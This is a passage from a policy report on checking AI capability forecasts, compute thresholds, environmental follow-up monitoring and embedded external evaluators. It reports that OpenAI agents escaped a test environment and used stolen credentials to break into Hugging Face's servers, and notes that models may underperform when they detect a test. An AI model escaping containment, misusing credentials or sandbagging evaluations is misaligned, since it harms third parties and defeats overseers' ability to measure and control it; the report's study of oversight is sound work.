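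These forecasts were about the industry on a certain date, and a developer that knows its own plans should be able to forecast a particular model more accurately. Two results on one test are also weak evidence of average accuracy. Still, these are among the very few forecasts of agents' abilities that researchers published in advance, for a specific date and with some account of elicitation.

### When the trend breaks

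A forecast based on dates assumes that progress will continue at about the same speed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that this assumption had failed. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, where all three researchers work, puts it between four and ten.

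Someone who extended the old trend from February would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November. The new line fell by about 0.12. The error of 0.10 is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, but would take almost three years at the old one.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the new speed will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up, and progress should slow down. This explanation seems plausible, partly because the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling before 2026 and its fall has sped up less clearly since. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that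 the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data. One version of the objection is that newer models train on more code, but Ivanov's results weaken it, because he found much the same pattern in open models whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

A developer would probably have been less surprised than outsiders by the break in the public trend. OpenAI knew how much compute it planned to use and which new methods had worked in small trials, so the break doesn't show that its scaling-law forecasts failed. Because a chart of past releases lacks that information, a regulator shouldn't rely on it to check a developer's forecast.

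Capability scores and loss broke their trends at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When the loss began to fall faster in 2026, METR saw no matching break in its own index or Epoch AI's. Three other METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise even when loss hardly changes. If they are right, a forecaster needs to predict both the loss and how well a model will use long answers, and past losses don't help predict how well it will use them.

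The industry's trend can also hide changes at individual companies. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's index scores each had one speed-up of roughly a factor of two, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. An industry-wide forecast made in mid-2025 would therefore have missed Anthropic's speed-up, even though OpenAI had already had a similar one.

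### Why compute is a weak substitute

Companies control how much compute they use, so they can forecast it accurately, and laws in the EU and California use it as a trigger. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws largely assume that models become more capable through more pretraining. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's recent losses show that it wasn't, but his point about the laws still holds, because a model's abilities depend on much more than the size of its pretraining run.

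Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. Anthropic is among the leading developers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just behind GPT-6 Astra at 166. California's threshold misses some of the models it was meant for, unless the few Claude models above it include all of Anthropic's strongest ones. A company with one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but the law's duties for new frontier models don't extend to its models below the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should miss fewer.

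Better methods make any fixed compute threshold less strict over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the same result took about one forty-fourth as much compute in 2025 as in 2019, a 1.9-fold improvement each year. At that rate, a model trained just under a threshold three years after it was set would be about as capable as a model trained with nearly seven times as much compute in the year it was set.

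These experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different, though there is little doubt about the direction. A regulator could regularly lower its compute threshold to keep up, but the threshold would then cover more small developers whose models pose little risk. Compute works better as a first screen than as a substitute for a capability forecast.

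A regulator also has fewer cases to learn from when few models cross a threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but that number could prove too high if other developers have cut their training compute in the same way. It would then take longer than it seemed to build a track record of 59 forecasts.

### From a test score to harm

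Most capability thresholds concern specific dangerous abilities, which a good forecast of general ability can miss. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall index score, but it scores 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator worried about attacks on software might scrutinize Claude Fable 5.1 more closely, despite its lower overall score.

Correctly forecasting a model's hacking score isn't enough to predict the damage it will cause. Suppose an official estimates yearly damage by multiplying four numbers: how many people want to carry out attacks, what share of them can get access to the model, how many more successful attacks each person with access carries out because of it, and how much damage each attack does. The capability forecast helps estimate only the third number. If each number is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent,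 the damage estimate is typically off by a factor of nine.

The third number could be negative, because software companies can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Whether they do depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they install the repairs, and a forecast of the model's abilities can't show either.

This is a good reason to attach legal duties to a capability rather than to a prediction of harm, as most company policies already do. It means accepting some precautions for models that would never have hurt anyone. Setting the threshold still requires a judgement about harm, because someone has to decide which score is dangerous. If that judgement is wrong, even a perfect capability forecast will trigger the safeguards at the wrong point.

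## Follow-up monitoring in environmental law and how well it has worked

After approving a project, a regulator can catch and correct some forecasting errors by checking what happens and changing the conditions of approval. In environmental law, this is called follow-up, and it has four parts. For a quarry near a village, monitoring means measuring the water level in the village wells every month. Evaluation means comparing the readings with what the company promised and with readings from a well too far away for the quarry to affect. If the water has fallen too far, the company takes corrective action, for example by pumping less water out of the pit. Communication means telling the villagers and the regulator about the readings and the company's response.

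Follow-up can test whether a prediction was right, or it can keep the outcome within limits. Suppose a company's consultants predict that the water level in nearby wells will fall by 20 centimetres, and its permit allows a fall of 50. If the level falls by 40, the forecast was out by a factor of two, but the company has kept to its permit. If it falls by 60 and the company reverses the fall within a month, the forecast was even less accurate, but the follow-up worked because the level was brought back within the limit.

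### Should follow-up test the prediction?

Under Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1992, follow-up was meant to verify the accuracy of the assessment and find out whether mitigation worked. In *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA*, the geographers Noble and Storey (2004) argued that the emphasis on accuracy was a mistake because it directed attention to what assessors had expected and away from what people wanted. They proposed that follow-up instead be used only to determine whether a project has met its environmental objectives.

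Their best example is the construction of the Hibernia oil platform in Newfoundland. The employment forecast for 1990 was about three times the actual number. In 1994, the busiest year, the project employed 4,019 people, but the forecast was 2,265. Residents had mainly feared an influx of outside workers into small communities, so the company housed workers in a self-contained camp and planned from the start how to enlarge it. The communities avoided most of the disruption even though the forecasts were badly wrong.

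The reverse happened at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Researchers there collected good data over a long period and found that the forecasters had underestimated the build-up of construction workers. The monitoring recorded a rise in crime but did not prevent it. There were 250 criminal offences in the first five months of 1990, mostly related to alcohol, about twice the previous year's monthly rate.

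Noble and Storey also doubt that verification has taught anyone much. Hibernia's monitoring programme was meant to test its social and economic predictions, but auditors could check only 8 of the 86. They had no monitoring data for 67 and too little for the other 11. Companies have little interest in research that mainly helps other projects. At hearings on the Voisey's Bay nickel mine in Labrador, the federal fisheries department wanted monitoring that would help explain how ecosystems work, while the company wanted to detect problems and fix them.

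In the Aberdeen audits, 697 of 791 predictions could not be checked, mostly because they depended on conditions that never arose. The audits have been cited as a case where vague wording and missing data prevented checking, but they are weaker evidence of those problems than the total suggests.

The reply to their argument is that without verification, nobody learns which forecasts to trust. Molefe lists learning from the accuracy of predictions among the benefits of follow-up. Noble and Storey accept that such learning has scientific value but would leave verification to government and university scientists. The lack of proof that verification improves forecasting is also weak evidence against verification, since eight checkable predictions could hardly have taught anyone much.

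Managing outcomes also depends on knowing how wrong forecasts tend to be. A company deciding how much spare room to plan for in a workers' camp would benefit from looking at the errors in earlier workforce forecasts. The outcome matters most to a company running a single project, but a regulator that will rely on that company's next forecast also needs to check the last one against what happened.

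### What four legal systems require

| | When monitoring is compulsory | Checking the predictions | Response to bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2019 Act | Every approval under the Act | Required | Minister can change the conditions |
| EU, Article 8a | Where appropriate, for significant harm | Not required | Mostly left to national law |
| Hong Kong | When the permit requires it, as it usually does for large projects | A usual aim of the monitoring manuals | Steps agreed in advance |
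| US, National Environmental Policy Act | No general duty | Not required | No general duty |

Under Canada's 1992 Act, officials only had to consider whether a follow-up programme was appropriate. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 makes a follow-up programme a condition of every approval, and still defines follow-up to include verifying the assessment's accuracy. The minister can also require an adaptive management plan, and can add or change conditions later, but cannot use this power to reverse the original decision.

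The EU added Article 8a to its directive on environmental assessment in 2014. An authority that approves a project must include monitoring measures in its decision "where appropriate". National governments must ensure that developers carry out the promised mitigation, and must set procedures for monitoring significant harm. The scope and length of monitoring must be proportionate to the project and its effects, and authorities can use monitoring that other laws already require. According to the amendment's preamble, monitoring should help detect unforeseen harm so that someone can remedy it, but Article 8a doesn't assign that duty to anyone or set a deadline for it.

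Hong Kong's system is much more specific. Large projects need an environmental permit, which usually requires the developer to follow a monitoring and audit manual. The manual specifies the monitoring stations, what to measure and how often, and requires baseline measurements before work starts. It sets an "action level" and a higher "limit level", and lists what the contractor, the monitoring team and an independent checker must do when a reading passes either level. For daytime construction noise near homes, the limit is normally 75 decibels, and one documented complaint is enough to reach the action level. Breaking the permit's conditions is a criminal offence. This approach suits noise and dust particularly well, because a contractor can stop making them within hours.

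The US National Environmental Policy Act imposes no general duty to monitor a project after approval. The Council on Environmental Quality's original rules allowed agencies to monitor, advised them to do so in important cases, and required them to carry out the mitigation they had committed to. Those rules have been repealed, so monitoring under the Act now depends on each agency's own procedures. Other American laws still require some monitoring, such as monitoring of the pollution factories discharge into rivers.

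### Trigger levels and agreed responses

Hong Kong's two levels are a simple form of adaptive management. A company starts a project despite some uncertainty about its effects, monitors the results, and changes its methods if the results get too close to a limit. A good plan specifies in advance how the company will respond to different readings.

The Ekati diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories has three levels for most measures of water quality. A reading passes the low level above 50 percent of a benchmark, passes the medium level above 70 percent, and reaches the high level at 100 percent (Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, *2024-2025 Annual Report*, 2025).

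A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If pollution rises by r points a year and takes d years to detect and another m years to fix, the trigger has to be at least r(d + m) points below the limit. At Ekati, monitors sample large fish only every six years. Suppose a pollutant in those fish stood at 49 percent of its benchmark and rose by 9 points a year. By the next sampling it would be at 103 percent, having passed 50, 70 and 100 percent without anyone noticing, unless other samples gave a warning.

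Critics object that adaptive management lets officials postpone hard decisions. A company can win approval by promising to deal with a problem if one appears, but by the time one does, the company has built the project and will lose far more by stopping. The promise can also be non-binding. In 2007 a federal court in California rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish that large water pumps can kill. Under the plan, certain readings would trigger a meeting of experts who could recommend changes, but nobody had to follow their advice.

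Canada's Federal Court took a similar view in the Kearl oil sands case. It accepted adaptive management where officials already had enough information about the likely effects and the possible remedies. On that view, a company can use monitoring to adjust a remedy it already has, but it can't promise monitoring in place of a remedy.

Ekati uses both kinds of trigger. When pollution in a lake passes one of the three levels, the company must write a response plan, so the decision about what to do comes later. The plan for caribou on the mine's roads is more concrete, with sightings and tracking-collar signals leading to closer monitoring and traffic restrictions. In 2024 the company recorded 81 short road closures and work stoppages, plus 51 traffic delays totaling 104 hours of lost equipment time. Two caribou still died in collisions with vehicles, the first such deaths reported at the mine.

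### How often follow-up happens

The missing data at Hibernia are fairly typical. The INTOSAI Working Group on Environmental Auditing (2016), a network of national audit offices, ran a survey in 2015 and found that the main weakness in how countries carry out EIA was a lack of monitoring, follow-up and verification. Twenty audit offices contributed to the list of problems. Eleven had audited EIA in their own countries, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Uganda, and the working group reports that every audit found monitoring absent or insufficient.

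These results don't show what share of projects went unmonitored, and auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. But audit offices in such different countries would be unlikely to agree if follow-up usually worked well.

Sometimes officials know about a breach and do nothing. Australian auditors found an example in a project to dredge a river in an internationally important wetland. The developer needed approval for a plan to create replacement habitat before the last stage of the work. It began dredging without submitting the plan, and its annual compliance reports were overdue. The government department knew this but had not told its compliance staff.

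In 2011, British Columbia's Auditor General concluded that the province's assessment office could not assure the public that mitigation was working, because it did too little monitoring and did not evaluate the results. Monitoring worked better in a case involving Canadian hydroelectric projects, whose reservoirs can raise mercury levels in fish. The responsible authority checked a company's annual reports against its own field visits, then made the company correct problems and improve its later monitoring of fish spawning.

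Molefe collects several explanations for the poor record, including a lack of money and staff for site visits, little outside pressure and weak penalties. Incentives probably matter most. A developer can't start work until it has finished the assessment, but once it has its permit, it faces little consequence for a late monitoring report.

### The watchdog at the Ekati diamond mine

Ekati, Canada's first diamond mine, began production in 1998. Most of the predictions about wildlife and water relied on data from a single field season, so officials had good reason to expect surprises. In 1997 the company and the governments signed a legally binding agreement that created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. The mine's owner pays for the Agency, which reviews the work of both the company and its regulators, keeps a public archive, and recommends changes but can't require them.

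The early results were encouraging. Noble and Storey report that outside evaluators praised the Agency's technical work in 2000. Its experts had pointed out changes in oxygen levels under the winter ice, for example, which led to better environmental management at the mine. The company's monitoring also became much better than what it had originally proposed.

The original assessment had named fish as something the project must protect, but by 2024 almost all the trout sampled in the lakes closest to the mine's main discharges and diversion channel had more mercury than the safety level for people eating fish there. The company accepted that the mine was raising mercury levels in trout in two lakes. The causes are not simple, since trout in a lake that receives no waste water also had high levels, which a study linked to nearby wetlands.

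Selenium, which can harm fish eggs, was also building up in fish downstream of the mine's main waste-water pond. The Agency saw possible early signs that whitefish were reproducing less, and asked the company to test their eggs and ovaries in 2026. The company refused to test them before the next scheduled sampling in 2030. It argued that selenium in fish muscle was below an American safety criterion, that discharges from the pond had stopped in 2022, and that egg counts had fallen in unaffected lakes too. These are reasonable grounds for not expecting harm, but weaker grounds for refusing a test that could have settled the matter.

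The Agency and the company even disagreed about which trigger level the whitefish had passed. In one lake, the average selenium level in the fish's livers was 12.7 milligrams per kilogram. The Agency said this was above the high trigger level of 11.3, while the company said in its report that it exceeded only the low one. Even with a numerical threshold, someone independent still needs to decide whether a reading has crossed it.

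The Agency could publicise problems but had trouble getting anyone to act on them:

- Ten of the 30 places where monitors sampled water seeping from waste rock and work areas exceeded the limits in the mine's water licence. The number of breaches of the licence had been rising for several years, and the Agency knew of no formal response from the regulator or the inspectors.
- Government inspectors checked compliance with the water licence seven times in a year, after the government had agreed to about twelve inspections.
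- The federal fisheries department made no meaningful comments on the 2024 fish results, although data on large fish arrive only every six years.
- Cameras meant to record traffic on three roads worked on 37, 47 and 70 percent of days.
- Of the Agency's four recommendations to the company that year, the company clearly accepted only one, to improve its air monitoring.

Then the owner ran out of money. It obtained creditor protection in May 2026, and a receiver took over in July to wind down the mine, according to The Canadian Press' *Receiver appointed to oversee winding down of Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T* (2026). That put the watchdog's funding in doubt. The territorial and federal governments asked Indigenous groups whether to end the agreement and dissolve the Agency, so that more of the available money could go to cleaning up the site, according to Blake's *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting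 down Ekati watchdog* (2026).

The agreement requires the Agency to stay in place until the clean-up of the mine is finished. The governments had not announced a decision by mid-November, when Blake (2026) wrote *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty*. The territorial government now manages the clean-up of a site with ten open pits and no final closure plan. It is under pressure to keep costs down and will no longer give technical advice in the public review. The Agency could disappear when independent oversight would be especially useful.

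The Agency clearly did well at finding problems and making them public. Nobody can say how much pollution it prevented, because there is no identical mine without an Agency to compare Ekati with. Its influence seems to have depended on cooperation from the company and action by regulators, and it got less of both in its later years.

### Features worth requiring

These cases come from a small number of projects, so they can't prove which rules work best. They do support five fairly cheap requirements.

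An assessor should make measurable predictions and state the assumptions behind them. Design changes made many of the Hibernia predictions obsolete during the five years between approval and the start of work. The company updated some of them in later plans, so a permit should require a new prediction whenever the design changes substantially.

Monitoring requires baseline data collected before the project starts and methods that stay comparable afterwards. At the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan, the company had collected about 7,000 samples over two decades. However, it changed its procedure for testing fish three times in the 1980s, discarded two years of data because of quality problems, and could not find the plots where it had first surveyed the vegetation. Regulators had approved the programme, but a review panel found that it fell below professional standards. By contrast,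 Hydro-Québec spent three years measuring baseline conditions for two power stations on the La Grande river. Developers seldom have that much time, so regulators may need to start collecting baseline data before anyone applies for approval.

A company should set aside the money for follow-up before it gets approval. At the end of 2024, the territorial government held about C$327 million in financial security for closing the Ekati mine. But the watchdog relied on payments from the mine's owner, so its funding was at risk as soon as the owner became insolvent. A separate fund, paid in advance and protected from creditors, would have kept the watchdog from competing with the clean-up for money.

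The original results should be published along with the company's summary of them. In its *Comments on the 2024 Environmental Agreement Annual Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025), the Agency accepted the full report but judged the shorter summary unsatisfactory, partly because it left out breaches of the water licence.

Finally, someone needs the power to stop work or reopen the permit. The INTOSAI working group describes a construction project in British Columbia where heavy rain and poor working practices threatened serious runoff damage. An environmental monitor with the authority to stop the work did so until the builders corrected the problem. At a golf course in Nova Scotia, builders also faced heavy rain and did not fully carry out the promised mitigation, but nobody monitored the construction, and the soil eroded.

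A penalty that stops all work at a site can be too blunt, though. In August 2026 Ekati's water regulator accused the mine's receiver of dumping leftover explosive material without permission. IDEX Online's *Ekati Mine Faces Possible Water License Suspension* reported that suspending the licence would in effect halt all activity at the site. Williams (2026), in *Regulator says it's now satisfied over PwC Ekati emulsion dump response*, reported that within days the regulator had met the receiver, declared itself satisfied and withdrawn part of its complaint. Regulators will hesitate to use a sanction that could stop a clean-up, so they also need smaller penalties and the power to change individual licence conditions.

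## How a capability forecast could be checked

Someone checking a capability forecast needs access to the developer's computers and records, and usually help from its staff. They have to find out whether the developer used the compute and data it declared, whether its small trial runs supported the forecast, and whether the later tests were good enough to judge the forecast by.

### Compute, data and trial runs

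Compute is the easiest input to verify because using it leaves physical traces. Suppose a company declares 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, pretraining should take about 58 days. An auditor can compare this with the cluster's job logs and electricity bills. If the chips were busy for 100 days, the company has to explain the other 42. Outsiders can do a cruder check. Belfield notes that satellite images can often show a cluster's power source, such as on-site gas turbines.

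Deciding which compute counts is harder. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that use compute thresholds. For example, a company might use an existing model to write training text for a new one. If the regulator ignores the compute used to write that text, it will undercount the compute used to develop the new model. But if safety tests count too, companies have a reason to run fewer of them. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that avoid both problems.

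An auditor can check the training data, which is too large to read in full, by sampling the files that the training code loads and comparing them with the developer's description. The auditor should look hardest for material, such as biological sequences or hacking exercises, that is relevant to a dangerous ability.

The developer should also hand over the results of every small trial run, including the failures. Otherwise, a company that trained 40 small models could submit only the 20 that gave the lowest forecast. The job logs would show that the other 20 runs took place.

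### A dated forecast that outsiders can refit

The developer should file its forecast before pretraining starts, in a form it can't change later. If the forecast is confidential, the developer can give the full document to the regulator and publish only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. Changing even one comma would produce a different hash, so when the developer later releases the forecast, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the original. The document should include a long random number, or a competitor could guess the forecast by hashing likely versions until one matched. The regulator must also accept only one forecast per run. Otherwise a developer could publish five hashes and later reveal only the forecast that came true.

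An outsider with the trial results can then refit the forecast. One good check is to leave out the largest trial run, fit the formula to the others, and see whether it predicts the omitted result. Another is to try a different formula, which nearly doubled the forecast score in the earlier invented example. When two reasonable formulas disagree that much, a developer's range that covers only one of them is too narrow.

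AI developers can change their plans midway, as the Redcar steelworks did, so a forecast also has to state which changes would void it. But a developer could abuse this rule by making a small change that voids a forecast whenever it was about to fail. A developer that voids a forecast should have to file a new one before continuing, and the regulator should publish how often each developer voids its forecasts.

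### A specimen record

The record below is invented. It covers one test and uses the 50-point threshold from the earlier examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filing date | 1 March, two weeks before pretraining |
| Compute | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining, 5 × 10²⁵ for post-training |
| Data | Sources and amounts listed; no biological sequences; 1 percent security-related text |
| Evidence | Results of all 24 trial runs, with the fitted formula |
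| Test | Network-attack tasks that an outside evaluator keeps private; share solved at the first attempt |
| Threshold | 50 percent |
| Elicitation | Best available tools, ten times the standard computing budget per task, two weeks of work by the evaluator |
| Forecast for the finished model | 38 percent, with a 90 percent range of 28 to 48 |
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 2 percent |
| Conditions that void the forecast | Compute more than 25 percent above plan; a new type of training data; unplanned post-training on security tasks |
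| Later tests | Every six months after release, or sooner if much better tools appear |

The range and the 2 percent come from the same normal curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. An auditor should check that such figures agree, because a company that wrote "28 to 48" and "0.1 percent" would contradict itself.

The developer also forecasts the score at three points in pretraining. A partly trained model can't use tools well, so the evaluator first gives a copy of it a short, fixed round of post-training.

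| Point in the run | Original forecast (90 percent range) | Revised forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of pretraining | 8% (3 to 14) | | 11% |
| 60 percent of pretraining | 14% (7 to 21) | | 27%, then 25% on retest |
| End of pretraining | 20% (12 to 29) | 35% | 33% |
| After post-training, before internal use | 38% (28 to 48) | 57% | 54% |

The first result is inside its range, so the run continues. The second, on day 35, is 6 points above the top of its range, and the company follows a procedure it agreed to in advance:

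1. It saves the model and pauses pretraining.
2. The evaluator retests the model with 200 new tasks. The model solves 25 percent of them, compared with 27 percent of the first 200. The combined score is 26 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.
3. The evaluator checks whether the tasks had leaked into the training data, and whether the company had changed its plan. Neither had happened.
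4. The company files a new forecast. The simplest method is to assume that the model will stay equally far ahead on the S-shaped curve that links compute to scores. The curve is steeper in the middle, so a lead of 12 points at this stage becomes a lead of 19 by the end, and the forecast for the finished model rises from 38 to 57 percent.
5. The new forecast is above the threshold, so the company must strengthen its safeguards before it resumes. It moves the weights to better-protected servers and cuts the number of staff who can copy them, which takes three weeks.

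The finished model scores 54 percent. The regulator should record this as an error of 16 points in the original forecast, and list the revised forecast separately. If revisions replaced the originals, any developer could look accurate by revising just before the final test.

If a result falls below the range, the evaluator should first suspect weak elicitation and try harder. The company should keep its planned safeguards until the later tests confirm the lower score.

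#### How often a good forecast would cause a pause

Even a developer whose forecasts were perfectly calibrated would sometimes have to pause. Each result has a 5 percent chance of being above its 90 percent range, so with four checkpoints and independent errors, the chance of at least one alarm is 19 percent. With ten different tests at each checkpoint, it rises to 87 percent. In practice the errors would be correlated, which lowers both figures, but a long list of tests would still stop many ordinary runs. The first response should therefore be a quick retest, and only a few tests should be able to trigger one.

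At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the cluster in this example costs $4.8 million a day, so a three-week pause costs about $100 million. The company can recover much of that by using the chips for other work, but it still loses the three weeks.

### How the results can be distorted

Differences in how text is divided into tokens can distort both a company's loss trend and comparisons between companies. OpenAI used a different tokenizer for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for this. Measuring loss per character would remove that problem, but a company could still manipulate the figure through training.

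In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite. A subtler version is more worrying, because a company under a loss limit could use it to hide a year of progress. If the model gives a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand, its average loss rises by about 0.02, roughly as much as OpenAI's loss fell per year before 2026.

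One proposal is for auditors to read the training code and datasets for signs that a company has hidden some of a model's abilities. Auditors could also give the model a little extra training to bring out those abilities. Some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could worsen the model's score on ordinary next-token prediction.

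Test questions that leak into the training data usually raise scores, because the model can remember the answers. For a test of dangerous abilities, this causes false alarms, so a developer has little reason to leak questions on purpose. Leaks can still happen by accident, and if the trial models have seen the questions too, the forecast will be wrong. The shared dataset that Larsen and colleagues suggest for measuring loss would also have to stay secret. The third party managing it would have to run the models itself or work inside each company, and would have to keep adding new text.

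Weak elicitation is the distortion that helps a developer most, so the evaluator should do its own elicitation and record how much time and computing power it used. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, requires a company to try about as hard to get a model to do a task as a malicious person with the weights and code might before concluding that the model can't do it. This includes training the model to attempt harmful tasks.

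Models may also score below their real ability when they detect a test, so a low score is weaker evidence of ability than a high one.

Better access doesn't solve every measurement problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If a test becomes too easy between the forecast and the result, nobody can tell how far off the forecast was. The developer and the evaluator should agree on a harder replacement test before the training run.

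### Outside evaluators in 2026

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The outcome of internal use also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

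Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

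METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether important findings depended on redacted material. This is a good minimum for any forecast audit, because readers then know when conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

OpenAI's programme is newer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems). The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time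 to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they lacked employee-level access. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but those commitments are weaker than Altman's promise.

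President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It creates no legal duties. Trump said he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

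Since 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from several companies before their release. It relies on agreements with the companies because no British law requires them to give it access.

OpenAI asks its assessors to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and the Accord's auditor checks whether controls work. None of these arrangements is mainly about forecasts, but evaluators who already have access to a company's systems could compare the filed forecast with the trial results for little extra effort, if their contracts gave them both.

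### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily that cooperation can break down.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

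OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

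The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking safety concerns to a news site and said OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors.

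Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The researchers' worst fears did not come true, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Critics say those assessors have too little access, but nobody has shown that the dismissals caused this.

In both accounts, an employee who talks to an evaluator needs to know beforehand what they may share, and the company needs to know that its secrets are safe. A forecasting rule could solve much of this problem by listing the documents an evaluator may see and requiring the company to name the staff who will answer questions. It should also let the evaluator tell the regulator if the company removes one of them.

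### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the EU requires developers to have their capability forecasts audited. California's SB 53 doesn't require outside audits of any kind, while the vetoed SB 1047 would have required them annually. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators in assessing a new frontier model, but it doesn't have to involve any.

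The EU's voluntary code is stricter. Signatories should use qualified independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. These powers would be enough to check a forecast if the Commission had enough staff to use them.

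Incident reporting is better developed:

- In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- New York's deadline, from January 2027, is 72 hours.
- Under the EU code, a company must send its first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These rules concern harm, dangerous loss of control and similar events. A model that scores 16 points higher than its developer forecast wouldn't normally count as an incident, so a forecasting law would need its own duty to report such errors. The penalties would also have to be larger, because SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than the cluster in the specimen costs per day.

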